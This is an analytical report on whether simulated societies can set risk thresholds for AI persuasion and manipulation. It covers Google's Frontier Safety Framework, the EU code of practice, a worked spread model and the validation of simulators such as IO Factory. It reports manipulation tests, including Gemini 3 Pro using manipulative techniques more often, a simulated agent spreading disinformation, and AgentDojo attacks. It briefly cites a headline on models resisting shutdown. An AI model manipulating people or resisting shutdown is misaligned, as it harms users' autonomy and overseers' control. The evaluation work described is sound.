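# Whether social simulations can justify risk thresholds for AI persuasion and manipulation

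## The argument from a simulated spread estimate to a risk threshold

AI developers usually test a new model for dangerous abilities before they release it. Some developers and regulators also set risk thresholds, which are stated levels of capability or estimated harm at which a developer or regulator must act, for example by adding safeguards or withholding a model. Other industries set risk thresholds before AI developers did, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. American aviation rules allow at most one chance in a billion per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable.

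*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. It defines manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion, which bypasses the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves persuasion to the company's other policies.

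*A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (Puelma Touzel, Sarangi et al., 2024) calls it ethically and logistically impractical to measure the damage a manipulative model would do by releasing it into a real society, and proposes working with simulated populations instead. A social simulation is a computer model of many interacting people, used to study the combined effects of their interactions. Researchers can run an AI-driven campaign inside one and count the simulated people it influences, which gives them a spread estimate. If the estimate is good enough, a developer could use it to work out the level of persuasive power that makes a model too dangerous to release without safeguards. A weaker estimate might still help to rank scenarios or give early warning.

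### Why manipulation is harder than a cyberattack

For cyberattacks, an analyst can write down how capability leads to harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the yearly harm from one type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm each success does. The probability of success is itself a product, because an attack runs through phases and every required phase must succeed, a structure engineers call an AND-gate. If an attack has four phases, each with a 50% chance of success, its overall chance is about 6%, and a defender who reliably blocks any one phase reduces that to zero.

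The structure also helps evaluators decide which parts of an attack to examine. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) collects representative attack chains and searches each for bottlenecks, the phases where help from AI would matter most. Cyber harm can also be measured in money, and it has a rough baseline. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. These advantages don't make the calculations reliable. Anterola and colleagues describe their parameter values as illustrative, and when they tried the same method on biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support a number.

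Manipulation has no such chain. A person might change their view slightly after talking to a chatbot, then repeat its argument to a colleague. If the colleague is unconvinced, the campaign still continues through other people. A passage collected in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) makes the general point that societal harm typically comes from a practice being widespread or repeated, and seldom from a single occurrence.

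Harm of this sort is also hard to see while it is happening. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give three reasons. First, a gradual change in someone's confidence or openness to other views leaves nothing for an investigator to copy and inspect, unlike a dangerous answer. Second, the cause is hard to identify, because if a person grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, responding to it, or both. Third, researchers have to choose which outcome to measure, over what period and against what baseline, and an average may hide a badly affected minority. They argue from an analogy with social media and do not show that repeated AI use is harmful. But their argument explains why passing tests of single answers is weak evidence about a model's effects on a population.

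Akbulut and colleagues look for small changes in their experiments, partly because they cannot ethically inflict serious harm on participants and partly because low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to a society. The scale of that societal harm depends on how people affect one another after their conversations with the model end, which an experiment on separate individuals does not record.

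### Agent-based models and language-model simulations

An agent-based model is a social simulation in which each simulated person, or agent, follows explicit rules. The modeller creates a population, gives each agent an opinion and a list of contacts, and writes rules for how opinions change. One rule might give an agent a 2% chance of accepting a claim heard from a contact. Another might have an agent accept a claim only after three contacts have accepted it. The computer updates every agent's opinion according to the rules and repeats the process for as many steps as the modeller wants. Who meets whom and who accepts the claim are partly random, so modellers run the program many times and look at the range of results. The final number of believers results from the rules and the network, so an outsider can inspect every assumption behind it, but its accuracy depends on how accurate the rules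 are.

A language-model simulation replaces the written rules with a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. The researcher gives the model a persona (a name, an age, some values and memories) and a description of what that person has just seen, and the model generates what the person says or does next. A separate program passes the result to other agents and advances the clock. Puelma Touzel and colleagues invented a town called Storhampton, where Bill and Bradley were running for mayor, and gave its residents accounts on a working server of the social network Mastodon. They simulated one day in half-hour steps and polled the voters at every step. In one version, they gave a single resident the goal of winning votes for Bill through disinformation and other manipulation. With 20 agents, Bradley had lost most of his early lead after five steps. With 100 agents, the lone manipulator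 made little difference. Other designs omit the social media platform. The simulation in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) places agents on a network and tracks how strongly each agent being persuaded believes a single proposition, recorded as one number, from round to round.

With either technique, the natural way to estimate spread is to run the same population twice, with and without the campaign, and take the difference. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) do this in *IO Factory*, using a simulator that they have run with up to 100,000 agents, but they add that the resulting figure "does not estimate real-world persuasion". Caution is needed because, as Li and Tao (2026) explain in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, an agent can produce a convincing transcript of a voter while reaching its decisions in a way no voter does.

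### The five premises

The case for deriving a threshold from a simulation can be set out like this:

1. Experiments can measure a model's persuasive effect on individuals.
2. A simulation can convert that effect into a number of people influenced across a society.
3. The resulting number is accurate enough for the decision.
4. Someone has judged, on other grounds, that a certain level of harm is unacceptable.
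5. So the persuasive effect at which simulated harm reaches that level is the threshold.

Arguments of this form are already used for other AI risks. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first set a limit on risk, then model the pathways from capability to harm and use the model to find the capability at which risk would pass the limit. That capability becomes the practical trigger because evaluators can test for it more easily than they can estimate harm.

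Premise 1 is fairly well supported. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Participants rated their belief on a topic in public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. They then either discussed the topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read static information cards, and gave their final view. They also faced choices with real consequences, including one about money. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed by subject and country, so there is no single persuasive effect to use in a simulation. The measure also doesn't separate manipulation from honest argument, because it records that people changed but not why. The frequency of manipulative tactics in a conversation did not consistently predict success.

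The effect also fades, and it changes with each generation of models. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that a conversation with a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 of those points remained a month later. The chatbots did no better than human-made videos and campaign advertisements. But *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reported that all four models in one of its studies had stronger effects than the human comparison. Any estimate of the effect should therefore specify the model, the date, the topic and the time since the conversation.

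Chen and colleagues also provide a simple real example of premise 2. To estimate the effect of a month of video advertising on YouTube, they took the 5-point effect that remained after a month, reduced it to 1% of its size because real viewers pay less attention than paid participants, and applied it to 42 million viewers, which gave 21,000 votes. For chatbots, the obstacle was getting people to talk to one. Advertisements on Meta's platforms shown to 130 million American adults would yield about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, assuming that the effect in the survey carries over in full. Both estimates multiply exposure by acceptance. Neither includes people passing the message on, which is the main thing a social simulation is meant to add.

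The same exercise illustrates premise 3. The 1% discount was the lowest figure given by the 12 experts Chen and colleagues surveyed. The median expert said 14%, which would turn 21,000 votes into 294,000, and the highest answer, 60%, would make it 1.26 million. All of these estimates would lead to the same decision if the limit were 50 million votes, but not if it were 200,000, because only the lowest estimate falls below that. Koessler and colleagues consider AI risk estimates in general still highly unreliable, so they want them to inform decisions but not determine them. They also point out that a threshold based on estimated risk gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. This worry applies with some force when a developer builds and adjusts its own simulation.

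Premise 4 is a value judgement that can't be derived from a simulation. A simulation might estimate that a campaign persuaded 200,000 people, but whether that is tolerable depends on what they now believe, what they are likely to do about it, and what society would give up to prevent it. Koessler and colleagues list the trade-offs that anyone setting such a limit has to settle: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to settle them. Legislators have begun to do so for physical and financial harm. California's SB-53, as Anterola and colleagues summarise it, defines catastrophic risk by reference to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Converting a number of persuaded people into casualties or dollars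 requires a further judgement about what their change of mind leads to.

Premise 5 is nearly plain arithmetic, but it holds only if simulated harm rises steadily with persuasive effect, so that the curve crosses the limit once. Everything else in the scenario, such as audience size and how much people talk, must also stay fixed, because a threshold derived for one kind of release may not hold for another.

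### A worked example

A very small model of spread is enough to show the whole argument at work. Suppose that a campaign uses an AI model to put a message before E people. The message wins over each of them with probability p, and each person won over exposes m more people, who respond with the same probability. On average, then, each person won over wins over pm others. This is the reproduction number, R, a quantity that epidemiologists use for infections:

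R = pm

Take E = 1,000,000, p = 0.02 and m = 40. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, although 2% is close to what remains of the 13-point effect that Chen and colleagues measured if one applies the median expert's discount for video advertising. The campaign wins over 20,000 people directly. They expose 800,000 others, of whom 16,000 come round; those 16,000 win over 12,800, and so on. Each round is 0.8 times the size of the one before, so R is 0.8. As long as R is below 1 the rounds shrink, and the total number won over, A, is the sum of a geometric series:

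A = Ep + EpR + EpR² + … = Ep/(1 − R)

Here that is 20,000 divided by 0.2, or 100,000 people. Four in five of them never saw the original message.

Now suppose that a regulator has decided that the number won over must not reach H. Setting A equal to H gives H(1 − pm) = Ep, and solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = H/(E + Hm)

With a limit of 200,000 people, p* is 200,000 divided by 9,000,000, or about 2.2%. The denominator is the number of exposures, direct and second-hand, that the campaign has produced by the time it reaches the limit. If nobody passed the message on, m would be zero and the threshold would be 20%. A developer who tested the model on individuals and ignored onward spread would therefore set the threshold nine times too high. Near the limit, a small increase in p can also have a large effect. In this example, a rise from 2% to 2.2% doubles the number of people won over.

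The limit could apply to the campaign's whole effect, as in the formula for p* above, or only to what AI adds. Many developers use the second, which they call marginal risk, although *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that their baselines differ. If a campaign without AI could reach the same million people with p = 0.015, it would persuade 37,500 people, and AI would account for 62,500 of the 100,000. If the human campaign were just as persuasive, as Chen and colleagues found in 2025, AI would add nothing unless it reached more people.

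The model comes from marketing. *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (Watts, Peretti and Frumin, 2007) argues that a message can benefit from word of mouth without "going viral" if advertising gives it a large first audience. The paper reports an R of 0.041 for a laundry detergent campaign, 0.583 for a gun control petition and 0.769 for a hurricane relief appeal. Seven advertisements on one news site had a combined R of 0.86, but the individual advertisements ranged from 0.51 to 0.97, and the best of them accounted for about two thirds of all the views. A value of 0.8 is therefore plausible, but these figures count clicks and sign-ups, and passing on a link is a much smaller step than changing one's mind.

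Their data also show that R should not be treated as constant. In the hurricane appeal, the ratio of each round to the one before ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 over the first six rounds of sharing. In the detergent campaign, it rose from 0.04 to 0.14 and then 0.19, so people who had heard from a friend recruited more successfully than people who had heard from the company. Watts and colleagues say there is no general reason to expect R to be the same in every round. For AI persuasion, there is a particular reason to doubt it, because p describes a model talking to a person in the first round and one person talking to another in every later round.

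The toy model also assumes an unlimited population. To win over 100,000 people at 2%, it needs five million exposures, each to somebody new, which is more people than a small country has. Once p reaches 2.5%, R reaches 1 and the formula stops working, whereas a real campaign would slow down as fewer people remained to be persuaded. The model ignores overlapping contacts too. Friends tend to share friends, so many of the 40 people whom each person exposes will have already heard the message. That reduces the number of new listeners, but it can make the message more persuasive if people need to hear it several times before they accept it.

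The estimate also leaves out the fading of persuasion over time. A is the number of people ever won over, including those who no longer hold the view on election day. If belief decayed for everyone as it did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, from 13 points to 5, only about 38,000 of the 100,000 would still be convinced a month after being won over. Some would change their minds back before speaking to 40 people, which would also lower m.

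## Where a simulated estimate could enter a release decision

No AI developer appears to have published a risk threshold derived from a simulation of spread. However, some of the rules developers use to decide which models to release would allow them to consider an estimate from such a simulation. Google's Frontier Safety Framework and the European Union's code of practice for AI models allow for this at different points.

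### Google's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind published the first version of the framework in May 2024. It was the third frontier developer to adopt such a policy, according to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Version 3.0 added manipulation in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the new category as covering models so persuasive that they could change their users' beliefs. Version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026. It was still the newest version on Google DeepMind's policy page, *Frontier safety*, in July, and it matches the changes that Rijo (2026) reported in September in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

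Google built the framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), capability thresholds above which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the manipulation CCL if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, and if this would reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the average of the possible harms, weighted by probability. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. Google puts no number on "substantially" or "severe". It calls the CCL exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and warns that it may change the CCL substantially.

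To set a CCL, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it. For manipulation, that means working back from a harm to a persuasive effect, as the formula for p* does, and a simulation could supply the link between the two. The quantities in the toy model have rough counterparts in the framework:

| Toy model | Framework 3.1 |
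|---|---|
| p, the chance that the message wins over someone who hears it | The model's ability to change beliefs and behaviour |
| E, the people the campaign reaches directly | The scope of the deployment |
| m, the further people whom each convert exposes | No named counterpart |
| H, the limit on people won over | "Severe scale", without a number |

The missing item is what people do after they close the chat. Leaving it out made the threshold nine times too high in the toy model. However, Google's framework doesn't rule out an estimate of m, and in two places its wording is broad enough to allow one.

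One place is the alert threshold, which Google sets slightly below a CCL so that a model cannot pass the CCL unnoticed between full assessments. In setting it, Google may draw on test results, expert assessments and "other sources of information", which could include a simulation. When a model crosses the threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and prepares a response. That usually means safeguards, but if the CCL still looks distant and the risk acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold instead. A simulation could help Google decide how far below the CCL to set the threshold. In the toy model, the limit of 200,000 people corresponds to a p of about 2.2%. An alert threshold at 2% would be crossed at half that limit, but a model only a ninth more persuasive than one at the threshold would reach the limit.

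A spread estimate could also enter later, when Google decides whether to release a model that has reached the CCL. Google treats a model below every threshold as acceptable, so the estimate would play no further part in that case. For a model that has reached the CCL, Google must judge whether safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and it supports that judgement with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. It considers how well the safeguards work, how likely misuse is and what it would lead to, how widely the model will be released, and past incidents. Besides its test results, it uses "expert-driven estimates of other parameters", and a simulated m could be one of these.

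At this stage Google also considers whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, which changes the baseline. In the worked example, AI accounted for 62,500 of the 100,000 people won over, because a campaign without AI had a p of 1.5%. If a rival's model with a p of 1.9% were already on the market, a campaign using it would win over about 79,000 people, so releasing the new model would add only about 21,000. The same simulation thus gives 62,500 for deciding whether the model has reached the CCL and 21,000 for deciding whether to release it. Both answers are legitimate, but if every developer compares its model with the best one already available, the combined effect of a series of releases can be large even though each adds little.

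Google also relies on an assumption about spread when it decides how closely to guard a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It recommends "security level 2+" for a model at the manipulation CCL. This level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to a security level defined by RAND, a research organisation. Google argues against stricter security because manipulation causes harm comparatively slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. A social simulation could examine both points, but Google's framework contains no estimate of either.

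### What Google has measured

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test of 610 people in Britain, recruited through the online platform Prolific. In the test, 421 people talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Google recorded changes of opinion and whether participants were willing to sign a petition or donate to a cause. Both Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures. The two models did not differ significantly from each other, and the results did not come near the alert threshold. The text of the report does not give that threshold, so an outsider cannot tell how far below it the results were.

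Google expressed the comparison as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If 20% of the flashcard group signed a petition and 30% of the chatbot group did (invented figures), the odds would be 0.25 and about 0.43, and the odds ratio would be about 1.7. A modeller can't use that ratio directly in a model of spread, which needs a probability. A ratio of 1.7 means about ten extra signatures per hundred people if 20% would have signed anyway, but fewer than one if only 1% would have. None of Google's measures counts the people whom a participant might later influence.

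The report does document one use of simulation, in which Google had a chatbot play a user with a decision to make and measured how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques when talking to it. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than its predecessor, whether or not it was instructed to persuade. Google found no evidence that this made the model more effective with people, and acknowledges that the test doesn't measure whether an attempt succeeds. Google therefore already uses language models as stand-ins for people, but one at a time, and only to see how the tested model behaves.

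The framework concerns the outcomes of manipulation, which include harm to a society, such as damage to its democracy. Google concentrated its tests on the high-risk domains that its own experts considered least remote, and it reports no estimate of the harm in any of them. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), it did estimate the harm in each scenario, using published literature, case studies and surveys of experts. It called these estimates highly uncertain, for lack of data, but used them to prioritise scenarios and to get an idea of the magnitude of the harm. For AI that speeds up AI research, it declined to estimate harm because the scenarios are abstract and have no precedent, and it set the CCLs by overall judgement.

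Either example could apply to manipulation. A simulation that could distinguish very large harms from small ones would be enough for Google to treat manipulation as it treats CBRN weapons, even if the simulation were not accurate enough to give a precise number.

Even a rough link between capability and harm can change how a developer classifies a model. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, and for a time Google could not rule out that it had also reached the critical capability level. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that require the strictest governance. It began to assess additional expected harm more directly and put less weight on capability in isolation. Under the new rules, the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although Google kept its safeguards in place as a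 precaution. Google considers the new version of the framework better calibrated to real-world harm. That may well be true, but outsiders would need the underlying estimates to check it. A developer with its own spread simulator could similarly move a manipulation threshold by changing a few assumptions about how much people talk to each other.

Google, by contrast, adds safeguards if it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL. If the limit were 200,000 votes, the range of 21,000 to 1.26 million from Chen and colleagues' survey of experts could not establish that a campaign would pass it, but could not rule that out either. An estimate that wide would therefore count in favour of safeguards under Google's rule, even though it would be useless as evidence that a model is safe.

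King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, presents the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues as the foundation of these tests, and cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. King lists the next steps as studying conversations about deeply held beliefs and the effects of audio, video, images and the ability to act as an agent. Most of this work would give a better estimate of p in more situations, but the list includes no plan to measure m.

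The assessment has grown since then. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, devotes about 14 pages to manipulation, including threat models, an assessment against the CCL and testing by outside groups. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has separate sections on cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, but none on manipulation.

### The European code of practice

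The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Google and OpenAI have signed. The safety and security chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks for their most capable models, including harmful manipulation. The assessment has several steps, which the code calls measures, and a spread estimate would have a different status in each.

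Measure 3.2 covers evaluations of the model and lists simulations as an example method, alongside question sets, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) and studies with human users. Signatories may therefore use a simulation but don't have to. A single simulated user, like those Google uses, would presumably count as a simulation. A simulated society is an odd fit for this measure because most of its inputs describe people and their contacts, and only a few describe the AI model.

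A simulated estimate fits better under Measure 3.3, which requires risk modelling. The signatory uses scenarios it has already developed to work out how its model could lead to harm. The signatories' joint taskforce discussed manipulation scenarios in March 2026. Agreed scenarios would help anyone building a simulation, because a scenario specifies what the simulation has to represent: who is running the campaign, whom they can reach, and which change of belief or behaviour counts as harm. The number of people influenced would still need to be estimated.

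Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate may be qualitative, so a signatory can rate the risk from manipulation as "moderate" without estimating how many people would be harmed. This makes sense for a risk that nobody can yet quantify with confidence, but it also means that a signatory does not have to build a simulator or publish its results.

Measure 4.1 comes closest to a threshold. Signatories use tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and these must be measurable and defined by what the model can do. Signatories may also use risk estimates. In the toy model, a company could define a tier as "p above 2.2%" and justify the figure with a simulation. It could not rely on "more than 200,000 people won over" alone, because that is not a capability and nobody can measure it before release.

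The signatory must also leave a safety margin that allows for the limits of its assessment. The code mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one consideration, which is a demanding standard for a simulator. If a simulator's past estimates had been wrong by up to a factor of two, the company would have to keep the simulated number below 100,000 to keep the real number below 200,000, and the threshold in the toy model would fall from 2.2% to 2%. If past estimates had been wrong by up to a factor of ten, the simulated number would have to stay below 20,000, and the threshold would be about 1.1%. That is lower than the 1.5% of the campaign without AI, so a model could fail the test even if it were less persuasive than the human campaigners. If the simulator has no record of past estimates, the company can't tell which of these margins is right.

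### Other developers

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Capability thresholds are common in these policies, but developers disagree about whether persuasion should have one.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among its seven risk areas and sorts models into three coloured zones. Green models can be released routinely, yellow models need stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red models have their development or deployment suspended. Most of the models the laboratory tested were in the yellow zone for persuasion because of their influence on people. The laboratory analyses each risk in terms of the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability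 that enables it. An estimate of onward spread would belong with the environment, since it depends on how people are connected and how much they talk. Sorting models into three broad zones also requires less precision than applying a single threshold, although a model near a boundary would still need a precise estimate.

Some tests that sound relevant measure how well a model resists manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports on AgentDojo, a test in which malicious tools and users try to divert the model from its assigned task, for instance to obtain private data. A model that resists these attempts may still be very good at manipulating people, so a modeller could not use the result as a value for p.

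In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its framework, where it had been since the original 2023 version. Google added manipulation to its own framework five months later. OpenAI chose to rely on its rules for how models should behave, limits on the use of its products in political campaigns, and investigations of misuse. Under this approach, no level of persuasive power triggers a decision before release, so the framework has no threshold for a simulation to inform. A spread estimate could still help investigators decide which of the campaigns they uncover to examine first, and they could compare the estimate with a real campaign. As a signatory of the European code, OpenAI must nevertheless assess harmful manipulation and define a measurable tier for it.

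## What influence simulators measure and how far they have been checked

Premise 2 requires a simulation to convert a model's effect on individuals into a number of people influenced across a society. IO Factory, which Olejnik and colleagues published in August 2026, is a good system for testing this premise because it records every step between a post and a change of belief.

### How IO Factory measures influence

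The main experiments use 10,000 simulated "civilians" on an imitation social media platform. Each civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for each attitude under study, such as trust in public institutions. In the active run, another 1,000 accounts campaign to raise or lower the average score. The baseline run has the same civilians, platform and rules, but no campaign.

A post has no effect until a civilian comes across it and the program logs an exposure. A language model, acting as a judge, then rates how relevant the post is to the attitude, which way it pushes and how persuasive it is, and attaches a level of confidence to its reading. The program puts these ratings into a rule that the researchers fixed in advance:

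change in score = persuasiveness × trust in the source × civilian's weight × repetition weight × sensitivity of the attitude × direction × judge's confidence

The repetition weight shrinks each time the same civilian sees the same post, down to a floor, and scores stay between 0 and 10. In an invented example, a post has a persuasiveness of 0.5, its source has a trust value of 0.6, the attitude has a sensitivity of 0.1, the judge's confidence is 0.8, and the remaining terms are set to 1. The post would raise the civilian's score by 0.024 points, so a visible change takes many exposures.

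In 13 matched pairs of runs, Olejnik and colleagues measured how much further the average score moved in the active run than in the baseline. One campaign with two aims raised support for eating insects by 0.132 points and trust in Russia by 0.130. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336 points.

All three shifts are statistically significant, with p-values below 0.001. If a campaign had no effect inside the simulator, each pair of runs would be equally likely to point in either direction, and the chance of all 13 agreeing would be 2 in 8,192. The shifts are therefore very unlikely to be due to random variation between runs. However, the test cannot detect errors common to all the runs, which use the same judge and the same rule. If the sensitivity setting were twice as high as it should be, every shift would be roughly double its correct size, but the p-values would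 hardly change. Running a thousand more pairs would make the simulator's estimate more precise without providing any information about real people. Olejnik and colleagues themselves caution that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

The two shifts of about 0.13 also came about in different ways. The program processed around 495,000 exposures for each topic, but 29.3% of those about eating insects changed a civilian's score, compared with 33.5% of those about trust in Russia. Civilians also wrote about Russia nearly three times as often as about eating insects. Comparing only the final shifts with real data would not show whether the simulator had the process right. The process matters for predicting what a safeguard would do, because limiting the number of exposures and making each one less convincing change different parts of it.

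IO Factory does not yet make the conversion that premise 2 describes. Its persuasiveness ratings come from the judge, not from experiments on people, although a developer could try to replace them with measured effects. Its result is an average shift, whereas the threshold in the toy model requires a count of people influenced. An average shift of 0.13 could mean that all 10,000 civilians moved by 0.13 points, or that 260 of them moved by 5 points and the rest did not move. In the campaign against public institutions, civilians' final scores were more spread out than in the baseline (4.71 against 3.87), which suggests that the movement was uneven. To produce a count, someone would have to decide how far a civilian must move to be considered influenced.

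The simulator does include onward spread, but its measures of that spread disagree. In the campaign against public institutions, civilians relayed almost nothing, yet by the end about 43% of the posts they wrote themselves were about the topic. A modeller's estimate of m would therefore depend heavily on whether relays or original posts count as passing the message on.

### Four kinds of check

Modellers distinguish between calibration, which means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches observed data, and validation, which means checking the output against observations that they did not use to build or calibrate the model. For simulated societies, the checks in use fall into four kinds:

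- Plausible behaviour: do the agents' conversations and actions look human to a reader?
- Match to individual responses: does a simulated person give the same answers as the real person they represent?
- Match to aggregate patterns: does the simulated population have the same averages, distributions or patterns of spread as a real one?
- Prediction of unseen outcomes: does the simulator get a result right when neither its builders nor its language model had access to the answer?

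Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, examined the checks in 35 studies of interacting language-model agents. They searched a database in March 2025 and followed up the references of the papers they found. They sorted the checks by technique:

| Technique | Studies using it as a main check | Studies using it as a supporting check |
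|---|---|---|
| Judgement by people or language models | 12 | 2 |
| Comparison with well-known social patterns | 14 | 6 |
| Comparison with data from people | 12 | 4 |
| Comparison with other models | 2 | 5 |
| Internal consistency | 1 | 3 |

Some studies had more than one main check, so the middle column adds up to more than 35. Fifteen studies relied entirely on subjective assessments, and 22 used them as their primary method. About half made some objective comparison with outside evidence. The classification has no separate category for predicting unseen outcomes, although one study held back part of shoppers' purchase histories and tested whether the agents bought the same things. One person did all the coding, which Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge as a limitation.

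They judge these checks by operational validity, which means that a model's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. By this standard, even a comparison with real data can test the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to show how a feed algorithm affects people, the modeller should examine what the agents share, how they react to what they see, and whom they connect with. Showing that the agents write like real users is little use for that purpose. To estimate how a claim spreads, the modeller would examine how often people repeat it and how often their listeners accept it.

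Larooij and Törnberg also explain why apparent successes can mislead. Language models are trained on a good deal of social science, so a simulation that produces an echo chamber may repeat a published finding rather than generate it from the agents' interactions. When one language model rates the realism of another's output, the check is partly circular. IO Factory has a related weakness because language models both write its posts and judge how persuasive they are. Olejnik and colleagues recommend comparing the judge's ratings with people's. IO Factory does better on repetition than most of the 35 studies, which relied on a single run. Larooij and Törnberg liken this to drawing general conclusions from one case.

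The field has grown quickly since that review. According to *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone, and work on validation had not kept up. *Position: Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) warns that people may start using unvalidated simulators for high-stakes decisions. It calls on researchers to stop expanding and agree on shared benchmarks, open data and reproducible tests.

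Li and Tao see a mismatch when researchers check whether agents are plausible, often from a few selected transcripts, and then draw conclusions about what an intervention would do. They add that much of what people do depends on what a platform shows them and rewards, so agents who converse realistically can still produce the wrong collective result if the platform is simulated wrongly. They also point out that researchers rarely have a real record of a whole group's behaviour to compare with the simulation.

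### From accurate individuals to accurate groups

The best results so far are for simulations of separate individuals. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and also surveyed them. They then gave a language model each person's interview and survey answers and had it predict that person's answers to other questions. The current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, reports 72.8% accuracy. When the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the simulation came fairly close to the practical limit.

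The model's accuracy depended on the detail in the interviews. When it received only demographic facts such as age, gender and political orientation, its accuracy was 60.4%, barely above the 59.3% achieved by always choosing the most common answer. Simulators that build their agents from short personas may have the same weakness. However, the extra detail did not improve predictions of how people would behave in games with real money.

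Predicting what people will write is harder than predicting which answer they will choose from a list. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) tested how well small language models predict real users' replies to posts and news articles, with 650 test users in each of three languages. Giving the models examples of a user's past replies helped more than giving them a written description of the user. Further training on real replies improved the results in English. In Luxembourgish, it made the replies more realistic in length but less similar in meaning to the real ones, so a simulator can become less accurate even as its replies become more plausible.

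Simulations have also produced good results for aggregate patterns. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups in 84.3% of cases from families of opinion surveys it had seen in training. On new questions, the model was less accurate than the commercial models in the comparison.

A risk threshold depends on how much people change when they receive a message. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether simulations that reproduce people's answers also reproduce such changes. They used an experiment in which researchers tried 11 ways of influencing climate change beliefs and behaviour on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three language models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions fitted to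 the human data, with average errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But the models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions' estimates. Across countries, accuracy on answers was almost unrelated to accuracy on effects, with a correlation of 0.10.

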